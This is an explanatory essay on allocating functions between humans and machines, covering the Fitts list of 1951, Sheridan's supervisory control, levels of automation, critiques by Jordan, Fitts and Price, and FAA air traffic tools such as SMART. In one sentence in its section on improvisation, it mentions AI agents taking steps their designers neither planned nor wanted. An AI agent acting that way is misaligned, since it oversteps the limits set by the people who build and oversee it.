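# Function allocation between humans and machines, from the Fitts list to levels of automation

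## What function allocation is, and the question of who optimizes

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a job a person does and which a machine does. Designers of cockpits, control rooms, factories and AI software all make this decision, even if they don't call it that. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* defines it as the design decision that assigns work functions to every agent in a team, human or automated. It is a subject within human factors, the field between engineering and psychology that studies how people work with equipment. The literature on function allocation goes back to 1951.

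### A reroute around a storm

Take an airliner in cruise, with a line of thunderstorms building across its planned route. A controller on the ground and a computer program have to get it past the weather. Between them, and with the crew, they have to cover at least the following:

- Sensing: collecting the aircraft's position, the wind, the radar picture of the storm and the positions of other traffic.
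- Predicting: working out where the storm and the aircraft will be in half an hour.
- Generating routes: drawing up paths that would clear the weather.
- Choosing: settling on one of them.
- Executing: sending the new clearance to the cockpit and flying it.
- Checking: making sure the route stays clear of the storm and of other aircraft.

A controller with a radar screen could do most of this unaided. A program could conceivably do all of it and inform the controller afterwards. Real systems fall somewhere between these two arrangements.

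NASA built the software Dynamic Weather Routes because the people who handle reroutes are busy during bad weather and may miss chances to shorten a detour. According to NASA, the software recomputes the trajectories of en route flights every 12 seconds and identifies flights that could save time. American Airlines began a trial at its operations centre in Fort Worth in July 2012, and *Dynamic Weather Routes*, a paper on two years of testing there, reports a saving of 3,290 minutes of flying. The users in that trial worked for the airline, so in practice a reroute can involve a dispatcher as well as a controller and a pilot.

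In September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, introduced a much larger system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). It combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to show where congestion or storms are likely to cause trouble, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reported that by November it covered all 22 en route centers, which handle aircraft in cruise, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) gave early results: since its launch over Washington, DC, the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes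 and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

The people and the software produced these savings together, and nobody can tell from the ten minutes how much came from the program's calculations and how much from the specialist who acted on them. Published accounts also differ a little on whether a person or a computer comes up with the solutions, though possibly both do. According to the FAA press release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, the platform combines its data to produce recommendations. The FAA officials quoted by General Aviation News describe specialists who look at the forecast and make the recommendations themselves.

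### The main terms

A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, described without saying who or what does it. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) warned in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* that people discussing a system easily confuse its equipment with the problem the equipment is there to solve. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes a way to avoid this. Engineering psychologists start from the system's goal, work backward to the conditions it depends on, and only then ask whether automation or a person would meet each condition more reliably and economically. In the storm example, the goal is a flight that gets past the weather safely and with little delay. The flight needs a cleared route, which must be chosen from candidate routes, which depend on a forecast, which depends on observations, and all of these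 can be described without mentioning a controller or a computer.

How finely to divide the work into functions is a matter of judgement. Choosing a route could be one function or several (discarding the bad routes, ranking the rest, approving one), and a function that seems to belong entirely to the human or the machine may turn out to be shared when it is divided further.

A static allocation fixes the division of work at design time, while a dynamic one lets the human, the machine or a rule change it during operation. The engineer William Rouse, quoted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), traced the distinction to the idea that in many situations either the human or the computer could do a task acceptably, so there was little reason to give it to only one of them. With dynamic allocation, the controller might pick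 every route herself on a quiet afternoon and hand the routine ones to the program when she has forty flights to move.

Letting a person decide when to hand a task to a machine only works if the person decides well. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a National Research Council workshop, cite a finding that relatively inexperienced operators may hand a task to an algorithm even when readily available evidence shows that they do it better and faster themselves.

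Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped develop several of the main schemes in this field. His *Automation* uses the term for any work that a machine or computer takes over from people because it makes fewer errors or uses less time, labour and other resources. This definition is broad enough to include a program that only computes suggestions and never operates an aircraft's controls.

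In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer that runs the task for short periods, monitors it and steps in when needed. The name comes from an analogy with office life. A manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the staff then boil the results down into a summary for the manager. Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps:

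1. planning, including setting subgoals;
2. instructing the computer;
3. monitoring what it does and making small adjustments;
4. intervening where necessary;
5. learning from the experience so as to plan better next time.

Monitoring and adjusting go round in a fast loop, while learning feeds back into planning only slowly.

Sheridan and Hennessy also distinguish a strict sense of the term from a broader one. In the strict sense, the computer must close its own control loop by taking readings, acting on the world and correcting itself, with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. An autopilot that follows the new route past the storm qualifies. In the broader sense, the computer need only turn masses of data into an integrated display or expand a brief command into detailed ones, so SMART would qualify on its display alone. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of control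 the computer is performing, since she sees and acts only through it.

A person also cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, and may not weigh every relevant factor even with all the information. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore want a good system to suggest courses of action, or at least to show the likely results of the alternatives. This advice is sensible, but following it gives the computer influence over choices that formally belong to a person.

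### Why air traffic control came first

For most of the early twentieth century, psychologists who studied work tried to fit the worker to the machine, mainly through selection and training. Military needs in the 1940s pushed them toward fitting the machine to the worker, and they soon had a large problem in civil aviation to apply this approach to. Aircraft from many places needed the same runway at about the same time and could not stop in the air to wait, so controllers stacked them in layers and usually moved them down one at a time. Delays occasionally ran to several hours. Fitts and a colleague had concluded that the main limit on traffic in the Berlin Airlift was the pilots' inability to keep their three- or four-minute spacing along the air corridors.

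Radar and automatic computers were expected to bring relief, and the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future American system, needed to know what equipment to develop. It paid for a study by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, who reported in March 1951. They asked, "What should men do and what should machines do?" They saw that the Board could not put this question off, because a decision to build a machine for some operation usually implies an earlier decision that the machine will do it better, faster or more reliably than a man. There were few rules for making that earlier decision.

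Fitts and colleagues laid out four possible futures for the controller. In the first, automatic equipment does everything, without operators. In the second, people watch the equipment and take over in emergencies, an arrangement the group distrusted because people with little to do become bored and inattentive. In the third, people perform a few critical functions, such as judgement and planning, inside a semi-automatic system. In the fourth, people keep primary control, with much better displays and computers to help them. Seventy-five years later, SMART, as the FAA presents it, seems closest to the fourth.

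The 1951 report contained what people now call the Fitts list, a comparison of human and machine abilities. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and rated the level of automation separately for each. By 2025 researchers were proposing scales for AI agents, programs that carry out many steps toward a given goal on their own.

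### Who should, who does and who answers for it

This literature covers three questions about a function, often without distinguishing them. The prescriptive question is who should do it, the descriptive question is who actually does it, and the question of authority is who has the final say and answers for the result.

The Fitts list shows how easily people confuse prescription with description. Read literally, it is advice to designers to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But de Winter and Dodou defend it as a scientific theory, meant to explain or predict the allocations that designers have already made, and they say explicitly that its aim in this role is not to guide engineering decisions. Such a theory could be accurate even if the allocations it predicted were bad. Engineers tend to want advice, and *Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho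 National Laboratory written for a conference on nuclear plant controls, looks for techniques that offer designers "more than mere descriptions of the roles" of humans and automation.

Authority is a separate question from who does the optimizing. Controllers who use SMART keep the final decision, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). Their authority to overrule the system doesn't establish who found the route, who compared it with the others, or whether anybody seriously considered rejecting it. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* proposes that, besides allocating functions, analysts mark the decision points, where an agent has a choice of action, and the responsibility points, where an agent identifies the consequences of its decisions. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* goes further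 and includes mismatches between responsibility and authority among the things to measure, along with workload and interruptions.

Suppose the written procedure tells the controller to compare all the routes on her screen, but on a busy evening she accepts the program's top route every time. Then a flight runs into hail, and the inquiry calls her in. The controller is supposed to choose, the program mostly does choose, and the controller is held accountable. Saying "the controller decides" is therefore close to useless unless it is clear whether this means her assigned role, what happens in practice, or her accountability.

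### What optimization means here

Optimization means choosing, from a set of options, one that ranks high by some criterion. The chosen option need not be the best.

In the storm example, the options are the candidate routes, the selection is the route in the clearance, and the criterion might be minutes of delay, provided the aircraft keeps a safe distance from the storm. Fitts and colleagues described control similarly, as the selection of one route from a set of alternatives. They borrowed the bit from communication theory, where selecting one of N alternatives takes log₂ N bits, or three bits for eight routes. Selecting a terrible route takes as many bits as selecting a good one, so the definition also needs a criterion.

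The criterion for optimization is often hard to define. Fitts and colleagues took safety and efficiency as the basic requirements of traffic control and devoted much of their report to how to measure them. One candidate measure was efficient use of the runway. Formal control theory is stricter and requires an objective function, a quantitative statement of how good a performance is, given its errors and the time, energy and other resources it uses. Sheridan and Hennessy doubted that designers of supervisory systems could supply one in practice. They also reported a common belief of the time that, for most complex processes, a human supervisor was far better at optimizing in nonroutine circumstances than any computer-based control system, partly because nobody could quantify the criteria. That belief is more than forty years old and tells us little about present computers. The reason they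 gave is still useful because it places part of the difficulty in stating the goal, before any search for a way to reach it.

One might expect an allocation scheme to show which party does the optimizing. The schemes divide a job into functions and assign each one, and the parts of an optimization look like functions: setting the criterion, generating the options, and selecting among them. If either the program or the controller does all three, that party optimizes, and if they share the work, the scheme should at least show how it is divided. Someone investigating a bad reroute could then tell whether to start with the program's scoring of routes or with the controller's training, and an airline unhappy with its delays would know whose priorities to argue with. A system's position on a scale of levels might also seem to show roughly how much of the optimizing has moved from the person to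 the machine.

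## The Fitts list of 1951 and the rule it implies

The oldest of the schemes is a list of eleven comparisons between people and machines, which takes up part of one page in an 84-page report by Paul Fitts's group. Most of the report deals with other subjects, such as cockpit displays, airport lighting and voice radio. Fitts and colleagues declined to say which of the ten authors wrote which chapter, so the list is named after Fitts, the report's editor, and may or may not be his work. De Winter and Dodou trace the nickname MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at") to 1970.

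In the group's view, humans surpassed the machines of 1951 in six abilities:

1. Detecting very small amounts of light or sound. On a dark night the eye can pick out a match flaring 15 miles away.
2. Perceiving patterns. People recognise their own car in different lights, from different angles and under varying amounts of dust.
3. Improvising and using flexible procedures. A machine of the time tried only the kinds of solution that its designer had planned for.
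4. Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part when it is needed.
5. Reasoning inductively, which means forming a general principle from a mass of observations.
6. Exercising judgement. An experienced controller can deal with an emergency unlike any she has seen by drawing on others that resemble it.

Machines surpassed humans in five:

7. Responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely. In one set of flight tests, disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls when they had to level the aircraft by instruments.
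8. Performing repetitive, routine tasks. Machines make fewer errors and don't get bored.
9. Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely. People find the erasing especially hard.
10. Reasoning deductively, which includes calculation.
11. Doing many different things at once. A person who is thinking hard can work on only one problem at a time.

The list does not seem to have been meant as a finished taxonomy. The summary at the front of the same report has twelve items because it lists speed and power separately, and it lists memory where the chapter lists judgement.

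### The better-at rule

Fitts and colleagues offered the comparisons as a starting point and gave no procedure for getting from them to a design. Readers supplied one by taking the list literally. If h(f) is how well the human performs a function f, and m(f) is how well the machine performs it, the rule is:

- if m(f) > h(f), give f to the machine;
- otherwise, give f to the human.

Applying the rule is a small optimization. For each function, the designer chooses between human and machine by comparing only how well each would perform that function.

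The list doesn't supply the two numbers that the rule needs, because it compares abilities, and most functions draw on several. Choosing a route around a storm, for example, takes pattern perception and judgement, which the 1951 list credited to humans, and calculation, which it credited to machines. Somebody has to measure how well each party does the actual job, and the people involved may be poor judges of this. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* describes an experiment in which participants gave themselves more tasks than a partner or a robot gave them. It links this to a known bias, in which people underestimate the time they need themselves and overestimate the time others need.

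Even with perfect measurements the rule can go badly wrong. The following numbers are invented, purely for illustration:

| | Task A, per hour | Task B, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 6 |
| Human | 2 | 5 |

Each job requires doing task A once and task B once, and the shift lasts eight hours. The machine is better at both tasks, so under the rule it does both. It spends three hours on A and five on B, and completes 30 jobs while the human sits idle.

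If the human now works on B for the whole shift, they produce 40 Bs. The machine spends five and a half hours on A, producing 55, and the remaining two and a half on B, producing 15. Together they make 55 pairs, an increase of more than 80%, although the human is still worse than the machine at both tasks.

Part of the gain comes from employing an idle person. Even if the human did A all day, which is the wrong choice, the pair would complete 36 jobs. The rise from 36 to 55 comes from choosing the right task, a principle economists call comparative advantage. In the time the machine takes to make one B, it could make 1.67 As, while the human could make only 0.4 of an A in the time they take to make a B. The human therefore gives up fewer As for each B, despite making Bs more slowly than the machine.

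The example depends on machine time being scarce. A second identical machine would raise output to 60 pairs without any human, and adding the human to the two machines would raise it to 85. The human contributes 25 pairs in either case, and whether they are worth a wage depends on prices. So a designer can use comparative advantage to divide work between parties who are both present, but not to decide whether to have both. That decision may matter more with software, since another copy of a program can cost very little.

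In a control room, the scarce resource is more likely to be the controller's attention. The rule can then fail in the opposite direction, by giving her every function she performs slightly better than the computer until she has no time to do any of them properly. Fitts and colleagues warned that a system will not work if it overloads one person. They also thought that, for any fixed sum of money, one combination of human and machine elements would probably maximise efficiency, but they did not develop the economics further. Finding that combination means comparing whole combinations rather than comparing human and machine function by function.

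### Reservations in the 1951 report

The group compared people with "present-day" machines and wrote that they could not foresee what engineers might build later. They acknowledged that some statements in the chapter rested on well-established experiments and that others were little better than informed opinion. For instance, they based their suggestion that people might cope better than machines with overload on the example of telephone exchanges. Automatic exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and informed observers believed that human operators would have got at least some calls through. The group called any general conclusion from this highly problematical.

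Fitts and his colleagues foresaw that automation could erode human skill. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may become worse at flying by hand, and one who always uses automatic landing equipment may lose the ability to land without it. This complicates the better-at rule, because h(f), the human's score at function f, depends on earlier allocations. Once a designer has given landing to the machine, the human's score at landing starts to fall. The original decision then looks better every year, until the equipment fails and the pilot has to land with weakened skills.

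The group worried more about monitoring. A controller who takes over in an emergency has to know what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before, and a bored monitor probably won't. They proposed reversing the usual arrangement so that machines would monitor people. Equipment could, for example, prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long divided the work this way, with people moving the traffic and relying mostly on automatic machinery to prevent collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute the proposal, and the group listed it among the hypotheses that needed testing.

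Fitts and his colleagues didn't commit to any of the four possible roles for the controller, which ranged from bystander to primary decision-maker. They framed most of their research proposals so that the results would be useful whichever role the controller ended up with.

The eleven statements include none of this, so someone who knows only the list will miss it. De Winter and Dodou complain, with some justification, that later researchers presented several of these problems as new discoveries and did not credit the 1951 group.

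### The list as a scientific theory

De Winter and Dodou go further and argue that the list is a good scientific theory of how designers allocate functions. They judge it by six criteria that psychologists had developed for models of the mind:

- Plausibility, or whether the assumptions are believable. They think the list captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines get the work they do better. It leaves out job satisfaction, learning and the organisation around the system, but every model leaves something out.
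- Explanatory adequacy, or whether the explanation is consistent with what is known. The eleven statements don't contradict each other, and they draw on the psychology of boredom, overload and short-term memory.
- Interpretability. Anyone can understand the statements.
- Simplicity. The list has no equations and no interconnected functions. De Winter and Dodou found only two simpler formulations, one of which leaves the big picture to people and the details to computers.
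- Descriptive adequacy, or whether it fits the observed facts. In existing systems, machines mostly collect data and run automatic controls, while people diagnose, plan and decide.
- Generalisability, or whether it holds for new cases. The list covers physical and mental functions alike and, they add more cautiously, has held up over time.

The list's interpretability and simplicity are hard to dispute, though they don't make it true as a theory. They probably explain much of its popularity. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of allocation methods in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique.

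Descriptive adequacy is the important criterion, and the evidence for it is thin. A proper test would use the list to predict whether a human or a machine performs each function in a sample of systems, then count the correct predictions. De Winter and Dodou instead cite other researchers' general descriptions of automated systems. The match between the list and later systems is also less impressive than it looks, because the 1951 group observed that machines excelled at the kinds of work that society had already turned over to them. A theory based on existing allocations will fit later ones that resemble them.

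Monitoring seems to be a major exception to the rule. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), a paper on AI tools for designers, describes a "monitoring paradox" in which organisations install automatic control because it performs better than people, then ask people to check that it is performing well. If functions went to whichever party did them better, and the 1951 group were right about human monitors, people would rarely be given this job. In practice, it is one of the most common jobs that automation leaves them. Monitoring isn't among the list's eleven items, so a defender could say the rule doesn't cover it, but the theory would then need another principle to explain who gets the work that the list omits.

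It is also unclear whether the theory consists of the eleven statements or the better-at rule, and de Winter and Dodou move between the two. The statements are partly out of date, and they concede that some may no longer be valid. The rule can remain true however technology changes, but it can't be used to predict anything until somebody measures the human and the machine again. De Winter and Dodou also slip back into giving advice, as when they write that if the machine surpasses the human "the function must be automated". This is odd, because they say the theory isn't meant to guide engineering decisions.

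The Fitts list has the advantage of making claims that can turn out false, and some of them have. Rival theories that stress how people and machines complement each other often make no definite prediction about whether a given function will be automated. Fitts himself had turned against the list by 1962.

A recent experiment by Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), comes closer to a real test. In it, 26 people used a tool mounted on a robot arm to repair simulated surface damage, shown as black rectangles on a screen under a transparent sheet. Pressing the tool on a rectangle removed it, and pressing harder removed it faster, up to a limit. Pressing where no damage remained created new damage, called overblending. The job had two functions, positioning the tool and applying the force, and every participant tried all four ways of dividing them with the robot.

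Following the list, Mol and colleagues expected better results when the human positioned the tool and the robot pressed than when the roles were reversed. This arrangement did lead to significantly less overblending. Participants also found it less physically demanding and frustrating, and felt more autonomous and engaged.

This supports the list on one narrow point, but it doesn't establish the rule, because the result of a pairing depends on how well the two halves of the task fit together as well as on who is better at each half. A person who has to match her pressure to a tool that the robot is moving may do badly for reasons unrelated to her ability to press. The fully robotic arrangement can't settle the matter either, because the researchers tuned it to work near the limits of human performance and then programmed in errors to give the supervising person something to do.

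Participants rated this supervisory arrangement second best for acceptance. Fitts and colleagues might not have expected that, given their low opinion of monitoring, but each participant did only five short trials of it, probably too few to get bored.

### The eleven items in late 2026

*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) describes a survey that tested whether people thought the list was out of date. For each of the eleven items, 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 people recruited through crowdsourcing in 103 countries said whether humans surpass machines or machines surpass humans. They judged machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which the 1951 group had credited to people. De Winter and Hancock add that the 1951 report had anticipated some of these reversals, noting, for instance, that engineers could build instruments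 to respond to light and sound outside the human range.

The survey measured opinion and didn't test any machines. It also predates today's language models. Nobody seems to have repeated it, and a repeat would be useful because opinion has most likely changed about the items that respondents assigned to humans in 2015.

Thomas Sheridan is blunter about the list. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, describes it as well out of date, since modern sensors and computers clearly exceed people in many of the attributes that Fitts awarded to humans. A rough version for late 2026 might look like this:

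| Ability | 1951 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint signals | Human | Machine |
| Perceiving patterns | Human | Machine, for most patterns it has learned from data |
| Improvising | Human | Contested |
| Long-term storage and recall | Human | Machine |
| Inductive reasoning | Human | Machine, where data are plentiful |
| Judgement | Human | Contested |
| Speed and smooth force | Machine | Machine, though people still do much of the fine handwork |
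| Routine tasks | Machine | Machine, but it depends which kind |
| Brief storage and erasure | Machine | Machine |
| Deductive reasoning | Machine | Machine |
| Many activities at once | Machine | Machine |

Pattern perception and inductive reasoning need the most revision. In 1951 no machine could recognise a car in changing light and from a new angle. By 2011 de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that beat people at recognising faces and reading lips under certain conditions. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a 2025 paper that proposes its own division of labour, assigns pattern identification in large datasets to AI. Few people in the field would now dispute that this ability has moved from the human column to the machine column.

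Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine capable of induction. Machine learning is largely induction in their sense, since a program derives general rules from many examples. They also had greater feats in mind, such as the original idea behind Einstein's theory. That was a high standard for the human column, since most air traffic controllers don't meet it. AI systems now produce original results in mathematics and science, so even on this reading the item no longer separates people from machines.

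The comparison between humans and machines on long-term memory has changed for a similar reason. The 1951 group knew that machines could store information but doubted that they could retrieve the relevant fact at the right moment, which search engines and language models now do routinely.

It is harder to judge whether humans or machines are better at improvising. The argument in 1951 was that a machine could be only as flexible as its designer made it. This no longer holds for AI agents, which sometimes take steps their designers neither planned nor wanted. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* nevertheless lists adaptability to novel situations as a human strength. That may be correct for power grids and railways, where new situations are rare and mistakes have serious consequences, but it is a general claim that isn't based on a direct comparison of people and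 AI.

Part of the difficulty with judgement is what the word means. Fitts and colleagues used it for the ability to apply past experiences that resemble the present case but don't quite match it. A program trained on millions of cases arguably has judgement in this sense. The 2025 paper leaves judgement to humans, along with ethical considerations, perhaps because people want a human to answer for certain decisions. That is a good reason to give a person authority over a decision, but it is not evidence that the person makes the decision better than a machine would.

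Four of the five machine advantages on the list still largely hold. Computers still calculate, respond to signals and erase stored information better than people do, and a system like the FAA's SMART does more things at once than any air traffic controller could.

Some language models have done badly at a routine task when it got longer. In the Stroop test, which psychologists use to study attention, a person names the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. According to SciTechDaily, researchers who gave language models lists of such words found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 91% with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, held steady up to twenty words and fell to 24% at forty. The researchers saw similar patterns in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but they ran those tests in September 2025, according to TechRadar's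 *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test*. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figures can't show how well AI does the task now.

They do show that "machine" no longer refers to one kind of thing. Given the ink colours as data, an ordinary program of a few lines would name forty or forty thousand of them without error. A language model can write that program, so a system that combines the two regains the machine's advantage on this item of the list. A designer applying the list in 2026 has to decide which machine she is comparing with the human, which the 1951 group hardly needed to do.

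Human abilities, meanwhile, stay roughly the same. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware* points out that reaction time and short-term memory don't improve as hardware does. The list therefore changes only in the machines' favour. Applied literally to the right-hand column of the table, the better-at rule would leave people with improvisation and judgement at most. The comparative-advantage argument then becomes more relevant, because even someone who is worse at everything can still do useful work, provided that machine time stays scarce.

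Recommendations to designers have changed less since 1951 than the machines have. An October 2026 review of manufacturing, *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, describes systems that may assign repetitive, hazardous and high-precision work to the robot and keep judgement, creativity, dexterity and problem-solving for the worker. Most of this could have come from the 1951 list, although in these systems the division can shift when the worker tires or demand changes. The review also gives a reason for involving people that doesn't depend on who is better at a task. A worker may know about an odd product defect or an imminent interruption that the system has no information about.

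Fitts and colleagues wrote that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should make the decision, close to where the information arises. They set out this principle mainly for dividing work among people. For example, pilots know about the ice on their wings and the fuel in their tanks, while controllers know about the traffic over a wide area. If the principle also applied to computers, it could give the choice of route to a pilot who can see hail ahead, even if a program is better at choosing routes.

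## Objections to a fixed division by comparing abilities

The rule that each function should go to whichever performs it better, human or machine, depends on having a score for both. Since the early 1960s, critics have doubted that the two scores can be compared on one scale, that they are available, and that they stay the same once the machine is running. Two of these critics, Fitts and Alphonse Chapanis, had helped write the 1951 report.

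### Jordan on complementarity

By 1963 people had spent about ten years trying to turn the list into a design method. Two experienced observers had recently concluded that no adequate method existed, and the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan tried to explain why. According to de Winter and Dodou, he thought the facts in every version of the list were correct. He objected to the idea that organised them, which was that people and machines are comparable. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a passage in which he blames dead ends of this kind on "the use of faulty concepts" and not on a shortage of facts.

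His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have no flexibility.
2. A complex system needs both flexibility and consistency.
3. Asking which of two parties is better makes sense when they offer the same thing, and people and machines offer different things.
4. Designers should therefore ask how a person and a machine can work together on a function, instead of which of them should get it.

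The first premise is weaker now, because a language model can improvise and may give two different answers to the same question, much like the human Jordan described. But the argument only requires that people and machines have different strengths. Price and Pulliam reached the same view in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* while working on nuclear control rooms, and urged designers to treat people and machines as complementary components.

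A defender of the list can reply that we can't know whether a human and a machine complement each other without comparing them. In the earlier production example, finding the best division meant measuring how fast each did tasks A and B. Jordan may well have accepted this, since Sheridan reads him as wanting to discard the comparison but keep the facts about what each does best.

Jordan's point is strongest when a person and a machine work on the same function at once. If a program proposes a route and the controller catches its occasional mistakes, the two together may choose better routes than either would alone. A rule that assigns each function only to whichever is better at it can't produce this arrangement.

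### The paradox of exact description

Fitts had published a more worrying argument in 1962. By then he thought he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it. Engineers could then presumably build a device that performs the function as well or better, and failure to build one would only show that psychologists don't yet understand the function. James Reason, a psychologist known for his work on human error, argued more bluntly in 1987 that a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and that the rest needs the ill-defined flexibility of a person.

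Spelled out, the paradox is:

1. To compare a human and a machine at a function, one needs an exact description of the function.
2. Engineers can build a machine to do anything that someone has described exactly, and sooner or later it will do it at least as well as a person.
3. So the machine eventually wins every comparison that anyone can properly make, and people keep only the functions that nobody understands well enough to compare.

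If this is right, a designer who follows the rule will remove people from the system one function at a time. Jordan made the same complaint.

De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious. They point out that the 1951 group credited people with abilities that nobody could describe in mechanical terms, above all inductive reasoning. The human column therefore contained entries that no machine could take over. The report's foreword also warned against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour.

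That reply was fair when machines could do only what somebody had described, but it no longer holds with machine learning. A program trained on examples can learn a function that nobody can describe, including the people who built the program. Face recognition is a familiar case. De Winter and Dodou mention machine learning a little later, as a form of induction by computers, but they don't return to the paradox.

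Machine learning also weakens the paradox as Fitts and Reason stated it, since engineers no longer need to describe how a job is done before they can automate it. The first premise was never quite right either. Building a machine in 1962 usually required an account of the method, but comparing abilities requires only a standard for doing the job well. An airline can compare two dispatchers by the minutes of delay on their flights without learning how either of them picks a route.

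These corrections make the paradox stronger. Comparing a person with a machine requires a way to score the results. That scoring method, together with plenty of examples, is also most of what engineers need to train a machine. So the functions on which people and machines can be compared are largely the functions that machines can learn.

This argument has gaps. A controller may meet a certain kind of emergency only once in her career, which leaves little data to learn from, and a machine that could learn a job may still cost too much. These gaps depend on data and prices rather than on any uniquely human ability. Deciding what the score should be is a different kind of exception, because testing whether a person or a machine does it better would require a further score, which somebody would also have to choose. A comparison of abilities therefore can't settle who should choose the score,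 though this doesn't mean that people are better at choosing it.

### Chapanis, Price and the missing data

Chapanis in 1965 and Harold Price in 1985 raised more practical objections, one of which was that performance is only part of what matters. Cost, maintenance, the organisation around the system and the values of the society that uses it can all change which allocation is best. A country with cheap labour and expensive spare parts might sensibly have people do a task that a richer country automates, even if the machine performs equally well in both.

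Another complaint was that the better-at rule always names a winner, even when both parties would do the job badly or both would do it well. Price and his colleagues dealt with this in a chart for designers of nuclear control rooms. Each function is a point on the chart. The horizontal axis runs from unsatisfactory to excellent human performance, and the vertical axis does the same for the machine. Following the better-at rule amounts to drawing a diagonal from the bottom left to the top right and checking which side of it the point is on. Price's group added further boundaries:

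| Region | Position on the chart | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance unacceptable | Strip along the left edge | Gives the function to the machine |
| Machine performance unacceptable | Strip along the bottom edge | Gives it to the human by default |
| Both unacceptable | Bottom-left corner, where the strips overlap | Redesigns the function, or keeps it only as a last resort |
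| Machine substantially better | Above the diagonal band | Normally gives it to the machine |
| Human substantially better | Below the diagonal band | Normally gives it to the human |
| Little difference | Band along the diagonal | Decides on cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs |

In the early days of aviation, people and machines were both poor at flying an aircraft. A rule that assigns each task to whichever does it better would have correctly chosen the pilot, but it would not have shown that the pilot was likely to crash. People and machines are both so good at sorting objects by size at low speed that it hardly matters which gets the work.

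Price's group put no numbers on the axes because each axis combines many variables that are hard to measure. A designer can use the chart to decide what to do with a function once she knows its position, but she has to find that position some other way.

The most damaging objection is that allocation methods assumed designers could look up large amounts of data on human performance and adjust them to the conditions of the new system. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," Price wrote in 1985. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed more than thirty years later.

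The shortage is understandable, because nobody has yet worked in a control room that is still being designed, and mental work is hard to observe. An operator may study the instruments for ten minutes and then touch one switch. Price and Pulliam found that most methods helped with tasks of hand and eye but not with the cognitive tasks that dominate nuclear and aerospace operations. Their firm had also examined recent purchases by the US Department of Defense, whose regulations required function allocation as a design step, and found no case in which anybody had done this systematically for a whole system.

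Robert Fuld reached a similar verdict from his experience as a designer. Hancock and Scallen recount in *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996) that he wrote in 1993 that formal function allocation was a problematic and frustrating approach to practical design, although major textbooks still championed it. They were more worried by the lack of any response than by the criticism. Fuld concluded in 2000 that function allocation was a useful theory but not a practical method, and de Winter and Dodou took up this remark when they defended the Fitts list as a theory.

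In 1997 the profession debated whether functions can ever be allocated on a rational basis. Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued that they cannot, and David Woods and Peter Hancock took the other side. Van Cott had earlier written a review of allocation methods with Price, so he was familiar with the methods he rejected. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises the debate.

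The best reply to the complaint about data is that designers rarely have all the data they want and manage anyway. Price and Pulliam proposed a procedure built on this assumption:

1. Give the machine whatever it must do, because regulations require it, the place is too dangerous for people or the reaction has to be faster than a person's.
2. Give people whatever they must do, such as developing strategies or deciding what events mean and how much they matter.
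3. Assign the remaining functions by informed judgement.
4. Check whether people can actually do the work that this leaves them.
5. Check whether that work makes a coherent job that an operator would accept.
6. Send anything that fails back for another round.

They considered the last three steps their main improvement because earlier procedures had stopped at an untested hypothesis. Later proposals are broadly similar. *Function allocation in complex systems* recommends an explicit allocation stage early in the design, involving several stakeholders, repeated revision and a discussion of risk. A 2019 review cited in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) treats allocation as exploring alternative divisions and the trade-offs between them.

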